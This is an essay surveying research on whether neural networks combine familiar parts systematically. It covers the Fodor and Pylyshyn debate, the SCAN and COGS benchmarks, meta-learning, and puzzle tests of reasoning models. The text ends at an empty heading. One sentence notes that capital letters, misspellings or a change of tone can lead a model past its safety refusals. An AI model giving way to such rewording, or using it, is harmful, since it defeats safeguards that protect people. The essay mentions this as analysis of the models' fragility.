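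Fodor and Pylyshyn supported their claim that networks cannot explain systematic thought by saying that nobody had offered an alternative to the symbolic explanation. That is a reason to prefer the symbolic explanation until a better one comes along, but it does not show that there can't be one. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that the argument fails, but that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples of Smolensky, Chalmers and others.

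Chalmers also questioned how much connectionists would lose by accepting that networks implement symbols. He imagined two behaviorists telling cognitive scientists that, because any theory of the mind must include conditioning, cognitive science merely implements behaviorism. But conditioning is only part of psychology, and the ability to combine concepts may likewise matter little for recognizing objects or controlling movement. A network that handles combinations symbolically could therefore still be connectionist in most other ways.

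Smolensky rejected the choice between ignoring symbols and implementing them. He argued that symbolic rules usefully describe language but only approximate what the network does, so they do not fully explain behavior even where they describe it well. In his view, the network is more flexible than a symbolic program because it satisfies many weak constraints at once. A network that merely carried out such a program would be as brittle as the program.

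### How systematic people are

Some critics denied that there was anything to explain. *Connectionism and the language of thought* reports that some connectionists thought the supposed regularities were spurious. McLaughlin (2009) writes in *Systematicity redux* that others claimed not even to understand what it means to call thought systematic.

The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that precise definitions of systematicity lead to claims that are either false or trivial. One such claim is that people who understand a sentence also understand any sentence made by exchanging words of the same kind. This is false if "the same kind" means the same part of speech, because "happy" and "asleep" are both adjectives, but English allows "the happy boy" and not "the asleep boy". If the claim covers only interchangeable words, it is nearly trivial, because those words can be exchanged by definition.

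Fodor and Pylyshyn gave some exceptions themselves. Understanding "kicked" and "bucket" does not help much with "kicked the bucket" when it means "died". "John and Mary went to the store" implies "John went to the store", but "John and Mary are friends" does not imply "John are friends". They thought such cases might show that thought is more regular than English.

These exceptions weaken the argument only slightly. If thoughts had no structure, we would often meet people who understood "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The argument therefore depends only on the weaker claim that human abilities are much more systematic than they would be without such structure. The evidence for this claim is strongest for simple sentences and weakest for animals.

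Symbolic theories, by contrast, seem to predict more regularity than people show. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that someone might respond differently to two sentences of the same form because one mentions Bill and they have had a bad experience with a person of that name. Defenders of symbolic theories attribute such lapses to circumstances rather than to the underlying ability. This is often reasonable, but it makes the claim about that ability harder to test.

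### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Hadley gave a more serious reply in 1997. They argued that a symbolic system does not have to be systematic either. The four-sentence language again makes this easy to see. Suppose its rules were:

- A sentence is a subject, then R, then an object.
- A subject is a.
- An object is a or b.

This system produces aRa and aRb but can never produce bRa. It is as symbolic as the earlier one, so whether the language is complete depends on the particular rules, not just on the system being symbolic.

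Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that symbolic systems are systematic by default, whereas a network needs something extra to become systematic. The restricted symbolic system needs separate categories for subjects and objects, and anyone who proposed it as a theory of the mind would have to justify that added complication.

That is an advantage, but it depends on another assumption, that evolution or learning favors simple rules. Otherwise, a simpler set of rules is no more likely to exist in people's heads. A connectionist can make a similar assumption, for instance that learning favors weights that treat all names alike. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Steven Phillips and William Wilson turned to category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, because they were dissatisfied with the argument from defaults. They used it to specify which symbolic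 theories have to be systematic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither symbolic nor connectionist theories can show that systematicity is a matter of natural law. Critics of connectionism would need a weaker requirement that only symbolic theories meet, and the encyclopedia finds no convincing proposal for one. The two kinds of theory therefore seem to differ in how much each has to assume, which is a weaker point than Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to make.

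### Which premises depend on the old networks

The claims about people and symbolic systems do not mention networks. The claim that a network can have one ability without a related one depends only on the fact that a network's wiring and weights determine what it can do, not on the number of layers, the amount of training data or the use of a hidden layer. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the same reasoning had already defeated the associationist psychologists of earlier decades, so they did not regard it as a criticism of only one generation of models.

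Their example of a network is now dated, because a transformer does not begin with a single node for the thought that John loves Mary. Its shared word vectors and matrices help it reuse what it has learned about "Mary". But someone could still train a transformer to answer questions about "John loves Mary" correctly and questions about "Mary loves John" incorrectly.

A new design could answer the argument only if it made such gaps impossible, or at least unlikely, but critics could then reply that the designers had built in a symbolic system. A better answer would explain how training makes networks systematic, the part Chalmers said was missing. For example, researchers could train many networks from different starting weights on the kind of language people hear. If nearly all of them became systematic, and the researchers could show why, they would have found the kind of mechanism Fodor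 and Pylyshyn asked for. Unusual training might still produce a network with gaps, but that would be no more of an objection than the possibility that a differently wired brain might have them.

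## Made-up languages as a test of recombination

Some philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, doubted that behavior could ever show whether a speaker has memorized the sentences of a small language or builds them from their parts. Russin and colleagues describe a test that could, which they credit to the philosopher Gareth Evans. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, a speaker can form 100 sentences like "Ann sleeps". The speaker then learns an eleventh name from a single sentence, "Zoe sleeps". A speaker who combines words will also understand "Zoe runs" and eight other sentences they have never heard, while one who memorizes sentences will have learned only "Zoe sleeps".

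Since 2017, researchers have given neural networks tests like this, often in artificial languages, where they control exactly which combinations appear in training. The tests measure compositional generalization, or correct behavior on new combinations of familiar parts. Passing them would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, but a network that fails a test people pass is a poor model of the human mind.

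### Learning to jump

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command translates into a sequence of actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump twice | jump, jump |
| jump left | turn left, jump |
| jump around right | turn right, jump, turn right, jump, turn right, jump, turn right, jump |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk |

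They trained recurrent encoder-decoders, the kind of network that Kirov and Cotterell used for the past tense, in 180 configurations. The table shows the best average score on each test.

| Commands held out for the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training included only by itself | 90.3% |
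| Combinations with "jump", which training included only by itself | 1.2% |

In the random test, a network trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, got about 93% of the new ones right. But a random sample contains every word in many combinations, so the new commands differ little from the ones it trained on.

Training for the "jump" test included "jump" by itself many times and every combination with "run", "walk" and "look", but the network could not carry out "jump twice". The result for "turn left" suggests that it failed because it had produced a jump only as a complete answer. It had produced left turns within many longer sequences, since "walk left" requires a left turn followed by a step. Unlike in Marcus's experiment with the four digits, where one input unit was never on, both the word and the action had plenty of training here, but never in combination.

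The network may have had too little evidence that "jump" works like "run", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training. With eight of them, the network got 38.3% of the other "jump" combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. So it could learn how "jump" combines, but only gradually. Oddly, one network that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

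Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small translation experiment. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its French translation to a network's training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions, replaced "daxy".

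*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Other researchers tried new designs, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results than earlier recurrent networks achieved. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every place in a sequence, also did better. But *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. Some systems with symbolic components scored 100%. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reports that methods developed for SCAN brought only limited gains on other tests.

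### English sentences and their meanings

SCAN covers very little grammar. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. A program generated about 24,000 training examples that deliberately left out certain kinds of sentence. It also generated test sentences of 21 kinds missing from the training examples.

Most of the gaps concerned words. For example, "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, but the test used it as an object in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Three kinds of test sentence had a new structure. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modified subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned", although in training they modified only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The other two had clauses or phrases nested more deeply than in training.

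Transformers and LSTMs got 96–99% of new sentences right when the sentences were of the kinds used in training, but only 16–35% when they were of kinds left out of training. Nearly all their correct answers on the left-out kinds involved words in new positions, and their scores on new structures were at or close to zero. A transformer five times as large did no better. Training on 100 examples of each new word instead of one raised the networks' scores, but not on new structures.

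*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that putting a word in a new place only requires filling a fixed template. On this view, new sentence structures are the real test, because people can understand an unlimited number of them.

### How much depends on the details

The low scores on COGS depended heavily on how researchers trained the networks. Kim and Linzen had followed the common practice of stopping when a network no longer improved on familiar kinds of sentence. Networks master those early but keep getting better at new combinations long afterwards. When Csordás and colleagues trained the same transformer for longer, its score rose from 35% to 65%. With a few more changes, a transformer reached 81%. The usual tests would not have revealed the difference, because all the versions scored almost perfectly on familiar kinds of sentence.

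Csordás and colleagues also changed how the transformer represents word order. Many transformers number the positions in a sequence, so a network trained only on answers that end by position 22 has not been trained on position 30. They gave the network the distances between words instead. When the training commands in SCAN needed up to 27 actions, this change raised the score on longer commands from 30% to 100%. With the original limit of 22 actions, the score rose only from 0 to 20%. That limit removes some combinations of words from training entirely, and these make up 80% of the test. The network could probably handle the extra length but was failing at recombination.

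A model's score also depends on the notation used for the answers. COGS formulas identify each thing by the position of its noun, so the cat is x_1 in "A cat rolled Lina" and x_3 in "Lina rolled a cat". *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) removed the "x" and the underscore from every formula, so that x_1 became 1. The meaning stayed the same, but a transformer's score on sentences with a new name as the object rose from 62% to 81%. COGS scoring also marks an answer wrong if its numbering differs from the expected one, even if the numbering is consistent and the meaning is the same.

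Simplifying the notation can also make a test too easy. Networks score much better on a version of COGS without variables, but Wu and colleagues point out that that version's formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs some zebra, possibly a different one, to walk.

Failures on new structures were harder to attribute to the test's design. Wu and colleagues list results from nine systems, some pretrained, and all nine scored 0% on sentences like "The cake on the table burned". The transformer that reached 81% overall scored 95% on new uses of words and 0% on new structures. Wu and colleagues got even simple networks to handle some new structures by changing the formulas without changing their meaning. But networks still struggled with the revised test that Wu and colleagues proposed, which no longer ties the numbers to word positions. A low overall score on such a test is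 therefore weak evidence of a limit on networks, and a high score may come entirely from the easier items.

### Practicing on many small languages

In their first paper on SCAN, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might discover general rules if it practiced in many learning environments with similar rules. They tried this with a small transformer of 1.4 million weights in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023).

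Each training episode had its own invented language, with four words for colors and three function words that rearrange or repeat colors. The language they kept for the main test had these function words, where "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue:

| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the color before it three times | "dax fep" gives red, red, red |
| blicket | Puts the first color on both sides of the second | "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green |
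| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red |

Training worked as follows.

1. A program made up a language at random and produced 14 study examples, each a string of words with the matching row of colored circles.
2. It joined the study examples to a query, a string without an answer, to form a single input.
3. The transformer wrote a row of circles, and backpropagation adjusted its weights according to the errors.
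4. Later episodes gave the same words different meanings.

In each of the 100,000 episodes, the network therefore had to work out the meaning of words like "fep" from the study examples.

The test used a new language and kept the network's weights fixed. One color word appeared in the study examples only by itself, as "jump" did in SCAN. Suppose this word is "zup" and means yellow, and the query is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The word "kiki" is applied last and swaps the outputs of the parts before and after it. The part before it gives red, yellow, red, and the part after it gives yellow, yellow, yellow, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red.

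Lake and Baroni gave the same task to people, who could look at the study examples while answering ten queries. Their analysis covered 25 people and excluded answers from any stage where a person had failed to reproduce the study examples in three attempts. The network's figures are based on answers drawn at random according to the probabilities it assigned.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
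| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The most systematic of ten trained networks got every query right when it always gave its most probable answer. The same transformer design got no queries right in any of ten runs of ordinary training on the 14 study examples.

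The resemblance in errors is less impressive than it looks. Lake and Baroni had measured people's accuracy beforehand, and in about 20% of the training queries they replaced the correct answer with one produced by a typical human mistake. The network therefore erred about as often as people. A symbolic model with the rules built in that made the same kinds of mistake predicted people's answers equally well. The network also tended to have trouble with the same queries as people did (a correlation of 0.79), which is more interesting, although there were only ten queries to compare.

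In a second experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Most people gave each word one circle, kept the circles in the order of the words, and gave different instructions different answers. A network trained on some people's guesses predicted the other people's guesses much better than a symbolic model with these three tendencies did, but only the network could learn further patterns from the human data.

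### Back to SCAN and COGS

The method also worked on the older tests, within limits. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of SCAN's verbs and directions, so that "jump" might mean "walk" in one episode and "look" in the next. The error rate on combinations with "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. On COGS, the error rate for words in new places fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

With shuffling, the word "jump" appears in many combinations during the training episodes, but with other meanings, and the action of jumping appears in many sequences under other names. So the network only has to connect a familiar word to a familiar action, rather than use an item in a way it has never practiced, and the study examples include that connection.

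The network got all of SCAN's longer commands and all of the new structures in COGS wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is unlike the study examples. They added that the network has no way to produce a symbol it has not trained on, so Marcus's problem remains. They nevertheless wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

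### More queries in the same language

In June 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas published new tests of a network that Lake and Baroni had released. They used a version trained only on correct answers, which had performed best. They kept the test language and the study examples but generated 100 new queries at random and tried each one with every assignment of words to colors. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under all assignments, 24 under some of them, and 25 under none.

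A later study looked closely at queries like "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". Lake and Baroni had tested the network on an almost identical query, which used a word it had seen only on its own in all three places where a color word goes, and it had succeeded. On the new version, its accuracy depended on which color that word stood for.

| Color of the word seen only alone | Correct, study examples in the original order | Correct, study examples shuffled |
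|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Green | 62% | 73% |

The colors are arbitrary labels, so a system that had learned the rules would do equally well with all of them. Lake suggested in private correspondence that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the average from 46% to 64%, but large differences between colors remained. Some wrong answers were defensible because they fit another way of grouping the words. If these count as correct, the network got 70% right with the original order and 86% with the shuffled one.

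Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "fep" from three repetitions to other numbers. In training, function words had always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn two to eight repetitions, with decreasing accuracy as the number rose, but it could not learn nine or one, although one repetition just leaves a color as it is. Outside the trained range, it even failed to copy an answer that was in the study examples.

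The failure with nine repetitions may be another case of the length problem in SCAN. Lake and Baroni's transformer identifies positions by number, and Csordás and colleagues had greatly reduced the length problem by using distances between positions instead. The length problem cannot explain the failure with one repetition, which requires a shorter answer.

New networks trained on different mixtures of languages were also fragile. When the training languages had no function words that produced exactly four circles, the network could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though its training included smaller and larger numbers. When all lengths from two to eight were equally common, the network had difficulty generalizing at all.

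Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had already questioned how new the test languages were. Lake and Baroni used 200 languages to check their networks during training. In 179 of them, the three function words had the same combination of meanings as in some training language, apart from the choice of words and colors. A network could do well by remembering combinations of rules and working out which word had which meaning.

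Woydt and colleagues also found inconsistent answers. In one language, a word meaning "twice" appeared in only one study example, together with a word meaning "thrice" that had several clear examples of its own. The network kept confusing the two and got only 41% of that language's queries right, its worst result among the 200 languages. They seem to have used the version of the network that had learned to make human-like mistakes, so some errors were to be expected. But that training called for mistakes in about a fifth of the answers, far fewer than the network made here.

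Woydt and colleagues think part of the trouble is that the network has to answer at once, so it cannot guess a rule, check the guess against the study examples and correct it. People in the experiment could do this, and took 23 minutes on average. Current language models that reason in writing before they answer can do it too.

### Does the network behave like people?

Lake and Baroni's claim can be judged by whether the network behaves as people do or by whether it helps explain why people are systematic. Their original result is good but narrow by the first criterion. A standard transformer learned new words from a handful of examples and combined them about as accurately as people did, but the test covered ten queries in one language.

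The later tests weaken the claim that the network behaves like people but do not refute it, because nobody gave the new queries to people. People got about a fifth of the original queries wrong, and they might well get wrong some of the 25 that the network failed on. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not behave like the network, and they think defenders of the method should be the ones to find out. They are probably right about the most striking cases. It is hard to imagine people who can learn a word for "three times" but not one for "once", or who do much worse when the new word means yellow than when it means green. Giving people the same 100 queries could settle the matter fairly easily.

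*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which Lake wrote with Griffiths and colleagues before Goodale and Mascarenhas's paper appeared, defends the behavioral standard. It argues that networks should face the same tests as people, who are not perfectly rule-like either. It still finds a gap between networks and people in compositionality, but a smaller one than ever before. It also gives symbols a different role, based on a distinction drawn by the neuroscientist David Marr. A grammar can describe the problem a mind has to solve, while a network describes the process by which the mind approximately solves it. On this view, one would expect occasional lapses from the grammar.

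Some evidence also suggests that networks can resemble people in how they learn as well as in accuracy. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that learned, by a similar method, to combine rules about colors and animals. Like people, it learned better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Does it explain why people are systematic?

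Goodale and Mascarenhas object that even a network that matched people's responses to every query would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism unless someone could explain what made the network systematic.

This is a fair criticism of what Lake and Baroni claimed, but it understates the value of the idea behind their method. Chalmers had said that connectionists still needed to explain how networks come to be systematic under a wide range of conditions, and meta-learning is a possible explanation. A learner that constantly has to work out the meanings of words on the spot will do better with a general method for combining words than with any list. Lake and Baroni designed no special mechanism for symbols, so the training produced whatever systematicity the network has.

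The evidence so far does not support a general explanation of this kind. The main results come from the most systematic of ten runs, but explaining why all people are systematic requires a process that succeeds nearly every time. The network was also trained on perfectly regular languages generated by a program, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that no child learns from anything like this training. They suggest that children may still sharpen their ability to combine words by constantly learning new ones. For this to explain human systematicity, very different childhoods would have to lead to the same ability. But in Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiments, changing how often the training languages used rules of different lengths was enough to disrupt the network's systematicity.

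## How large language models handle new combinations

Researchers knew exactly which combinations their networks had seen in SCAN and COGS, but nobody knows this about a large language model trained on trillions of word pieces. If the model answers an odd question correctly, it may have combined familiar parts in a new way, or the answer may have been in its training data. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by searching that data, by inventing tasks that nobody is likely to have written about, and by making well-known puzzles much longer.

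### New sentences

In a 2023 study, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2's new text was mostly grammatical, and they also measured how new it was. According to Griffiths and colleagues, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Syntactic structure is the way a sentence divides into phrases, whatever the words, so "The dog chased a cat" and "The child ate a pear" have the same one.

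Long sentences have so many possible structures that most are likely to be new, whoever writes them. GPT-2 also produced new word sequences at about the same rate as human writers. Mistakes such as "the dog are barking" can also produce new structures, but GPT-2 made few such mistakes. This is good evidence of productivity in syntax, though not in meaning, where GPT-2 did worse.

### Languages that exist only in the prompt

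Language models are often described as "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to how often they occur together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested a strong version of this claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026). They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples, and chose rules that made the right answer look nothing like ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 answers from each for every rule.

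One group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might use these pairs simply because they are in the prompt. To check this, the researchers asked for an ordinary story, an ordinary story with the pairs listed in the prompt, and a story in a new language built from the pairs. The table shows the typical share of rare pairs in three models' stories, after the researchers removed any surrounding text.

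| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Listing the pairs had a small effect, and telling the models to use them had a large one. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, hardly used the pairs in either case.

In a second task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with "-qw". When also instructed to make the added verb unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs but marked fewer of them correctly.

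The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems. In the first system, "-qw" marks the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copies "-qw" from the first system to the second turns the past into the future. One such task combined about 15 requirements, and all the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did.

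Another translation task had about 17 requirements and used numbers and punctuation marks in place of letters, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the model's answer has the same mix of short character sequences as the correct one, Qwen with reasoning typically scored 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.06. OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen with reasoning occasionally got a translation exactly right.

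The answers are unlikely to have come from the training data. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 typical strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The results are good evidence against the strong claim, at least for the better models. But familiarity still mattered a lot. Writing in the new language involved only one main rule, yet most models did worse on it than on the verb task, which had two or three rules but left the rest of the sentence in English.

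These models are well behind the best of late 2026. Scores have risen quickly on ARC-AGI, a series of tests made up of unfamiliar puzzles. The third version, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on it. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). It also scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

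### Scale and variety

Two studies of images from 2025 suggest that size alone does not make networks better at recombining what they have learned, at least for small networks. *COGITAO* (2025) reports that networks with 25 million weights did no better than networks with one million at applying new combinations of familiar visual operations. This is weak evidence about Kimi K3, which has about 100,000 times as many weights as the largest of these networks. The paper also cites a study that did find a benefit from size.

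*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the training data instead. For example, a network might be trained on red squares, red circles and blue squares, then tested on blue circles. Accuracy fell by 27–95% on such unseen combinations, and adding more images of the familiar combinations was not enough to fix this. Adding more values, such as more colors or shapes, helped even when the total number of images stayed the same. A network can succeed by memorizing the pairs when there are only two colors and two shapes, but memorizing becomes harder as there are more of each.

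Text from the internet is vast and varied, so comparing small and large language models cannot easily separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its variety. Variety may matter more than amount.

### Matching properties to objects

Programs that produce images from descriptions can combine things that have probably never appeared together. Griffiths and colleagues show a picture by OpenAI's DALL-E 3 of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. But they report that, as of August 2025, such models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, and have trouble with many properties at once or with statistically rare combinations. Given a prompt for a red cube and a blue sphere, a model might draw a blue cube and a red sphere.

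This resembles the difficulty Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would have in keeping track of who loves whom. A model that gets the colors right most of the time has some way of linking them to objects, so its errors show only that the link is unreliable.

A picture of a bear on a skateboard is also a fairly easy case, because bears are usually on top of things and skateboards underneath. A picture of a skateboard on a bear would be a better test.

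### Familiar wording and familiar tasks

A systematic reasoner should give the same answer to the same problem however someone words it. In tests of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, changing only the numbers in a simple question about a girl's brothers and sisters made accuracy vary widely, in some cases falling almost to zero. Griffiths and colleagues describe a similar fragility in safety training, where capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

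They also note that the statistics of the training data can interfere with systematic reasoning. If one answer is much more common in text than another, a model may favor it even when the other is correct. Language models are trained to predict text, so how common an answer is probably has some effect.

More recent models still do better with familiar wording. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a puzzle about stacking blocks, then the same puzzle as an abstract problem about a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The model solved the ordinary version with more than 100 blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail at about 90 and failed consistently after 150. The unfamiliar version was harder, but the model could still solve large problems that didn't mention blocks, tables or towers.

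### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether models that reason in writing have general methods for solving problems. They used four puzzles they could lengthen without changing the rules.

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
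- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: take pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving anyone with somebody else's partner unless their own is present.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible.

In the Tower of Hanoi, moving n disks requires moving the smaller n − 1 out of the way, then the largest, then the smaller ones back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

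The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others. On easy puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. On puzzles of medium length, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some length, accuracy fell to zero for both. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

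Two further results seemed especially damaging. The models did no better when given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, even though following a method should be easier than finding one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that long River Crossing solutions are scarce on the web, so the models had rarely seen any in training.

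### Replies to the Apple paper

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out a serious mistake in the River Crossing test. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs, but models still received a score of zero for not solving it.

Lawsen's other objection was that the models had reached their token limit or stopped early to avoid reaching it. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. However, most models failed before nine disks, and the solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replied that models often cut a long answer short before they reach the limit, and some had written that they were doing so.

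When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the models may have remembered the program, since it is a standard exercise for beginners. But the program expresses the general method, which works for any number of disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). They used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The Apple paper's result for the larger River Crossing puzzles is therefore not evidence about reasoning, although the failures it reports with three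 pairs still count.

The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the model for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

### Why long solutions fail

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) use the way a model's performance declines to test whether it is reasoning step by step or matching patterns. They expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, because a sudden collapse looks like the failure of a method that only worked on small cases.

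The test is unreliable, because small errors can produce the same curve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that attention is slightly inaccurate at every position, and that the inaccuracies add up until they tip the model toward a wrong token. They describe accuracy with two numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways in which an answer can go wrong. If q is 2, their formula for a task of length c reduces to

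accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The length is squared because the inaccuracies tend to add up instead of canceling out. Suppose r is 1/90,000 and c is the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 255 | 75% |
| 9 | 511 | 29% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8% |

Nothing about the method changes between seven disks and ten. The drop is steep because each disk doubles the number of moves.

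Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, using 200,000 prompts. The formula fit well for several tasks, including reversing a list, but less well for others, and it failed completely in one case. Other kinds of accumulating error might give a similar curve, so the fit does not prove that attention causes the errors.

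If the difficulty is in carrying out many steps, dividing up the work should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted a language model for one move at a time, repeating each prompt until one answer had been given sufficiently more often than any other.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that voting on each move works only if errors are rare and scattered. They gave models the solution method and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time with up to 12 disks. If three independent answers each have an 8% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. In Checker Jumping, however, there were a few moves that a model got wrong more than half the time. If each answer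 has a 60% chance of being the same wrong one, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, so voting increases the error rate.

Different models had trouble with different moves, so those moves were not simply the hardest ones in the puzzle. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models follow the method and make only occasional mistakes, because a program that applied one rule to every position would not get stuck at particular ones. But the models often corrected themselves when they could look ahead. Pushkin and Abbé had them predict eight moves at a time and combined predictions from neighboring positions. With 15 checkers of each color, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from zero to 100%.

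### Newer models on the same puzzles

Later models can solve longer puzzles without such help, though their performance varies. Bohnet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-5 solved Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. In their own tests, the conventional planning program LAMA began to struggle with about 25 blocks to stack, far earlier than Gemini 3 Pro did.

The puzzles were simpler than their size suggests. In the main version, no two of the blocks to be stacked were in the same tower, so the model could uncover each one and add it to the new stack. When each tower contained two of those blocks, the model still produced valid plans for about 58% of the problems, but the plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Even in the main version, the model found the shortest possible plan for only 21% of the problems, which seems to contradict the claim elsewhere in the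 work that its successful plans were optimal.

Utsho and colleagues tested models on nine kinds of puzzle in April 2026 and found that every model failed at some level of difficulty. The best model varied by puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, while GPT-5 Pro was by far the best at Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem. A model with one general method for keeping track of states should perform more evenly across puzzles. However, the models had to work without tools, and a single illegal move or badly formatted answer counted as a failure.

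The puzzles therefore support a narrower conclusion than the Apple paper drew. Models in 2025 could often state a general method but could not reliably carry it out by hand. Later models can carry out a method for longer before failing.

### Proofs that nobody had written

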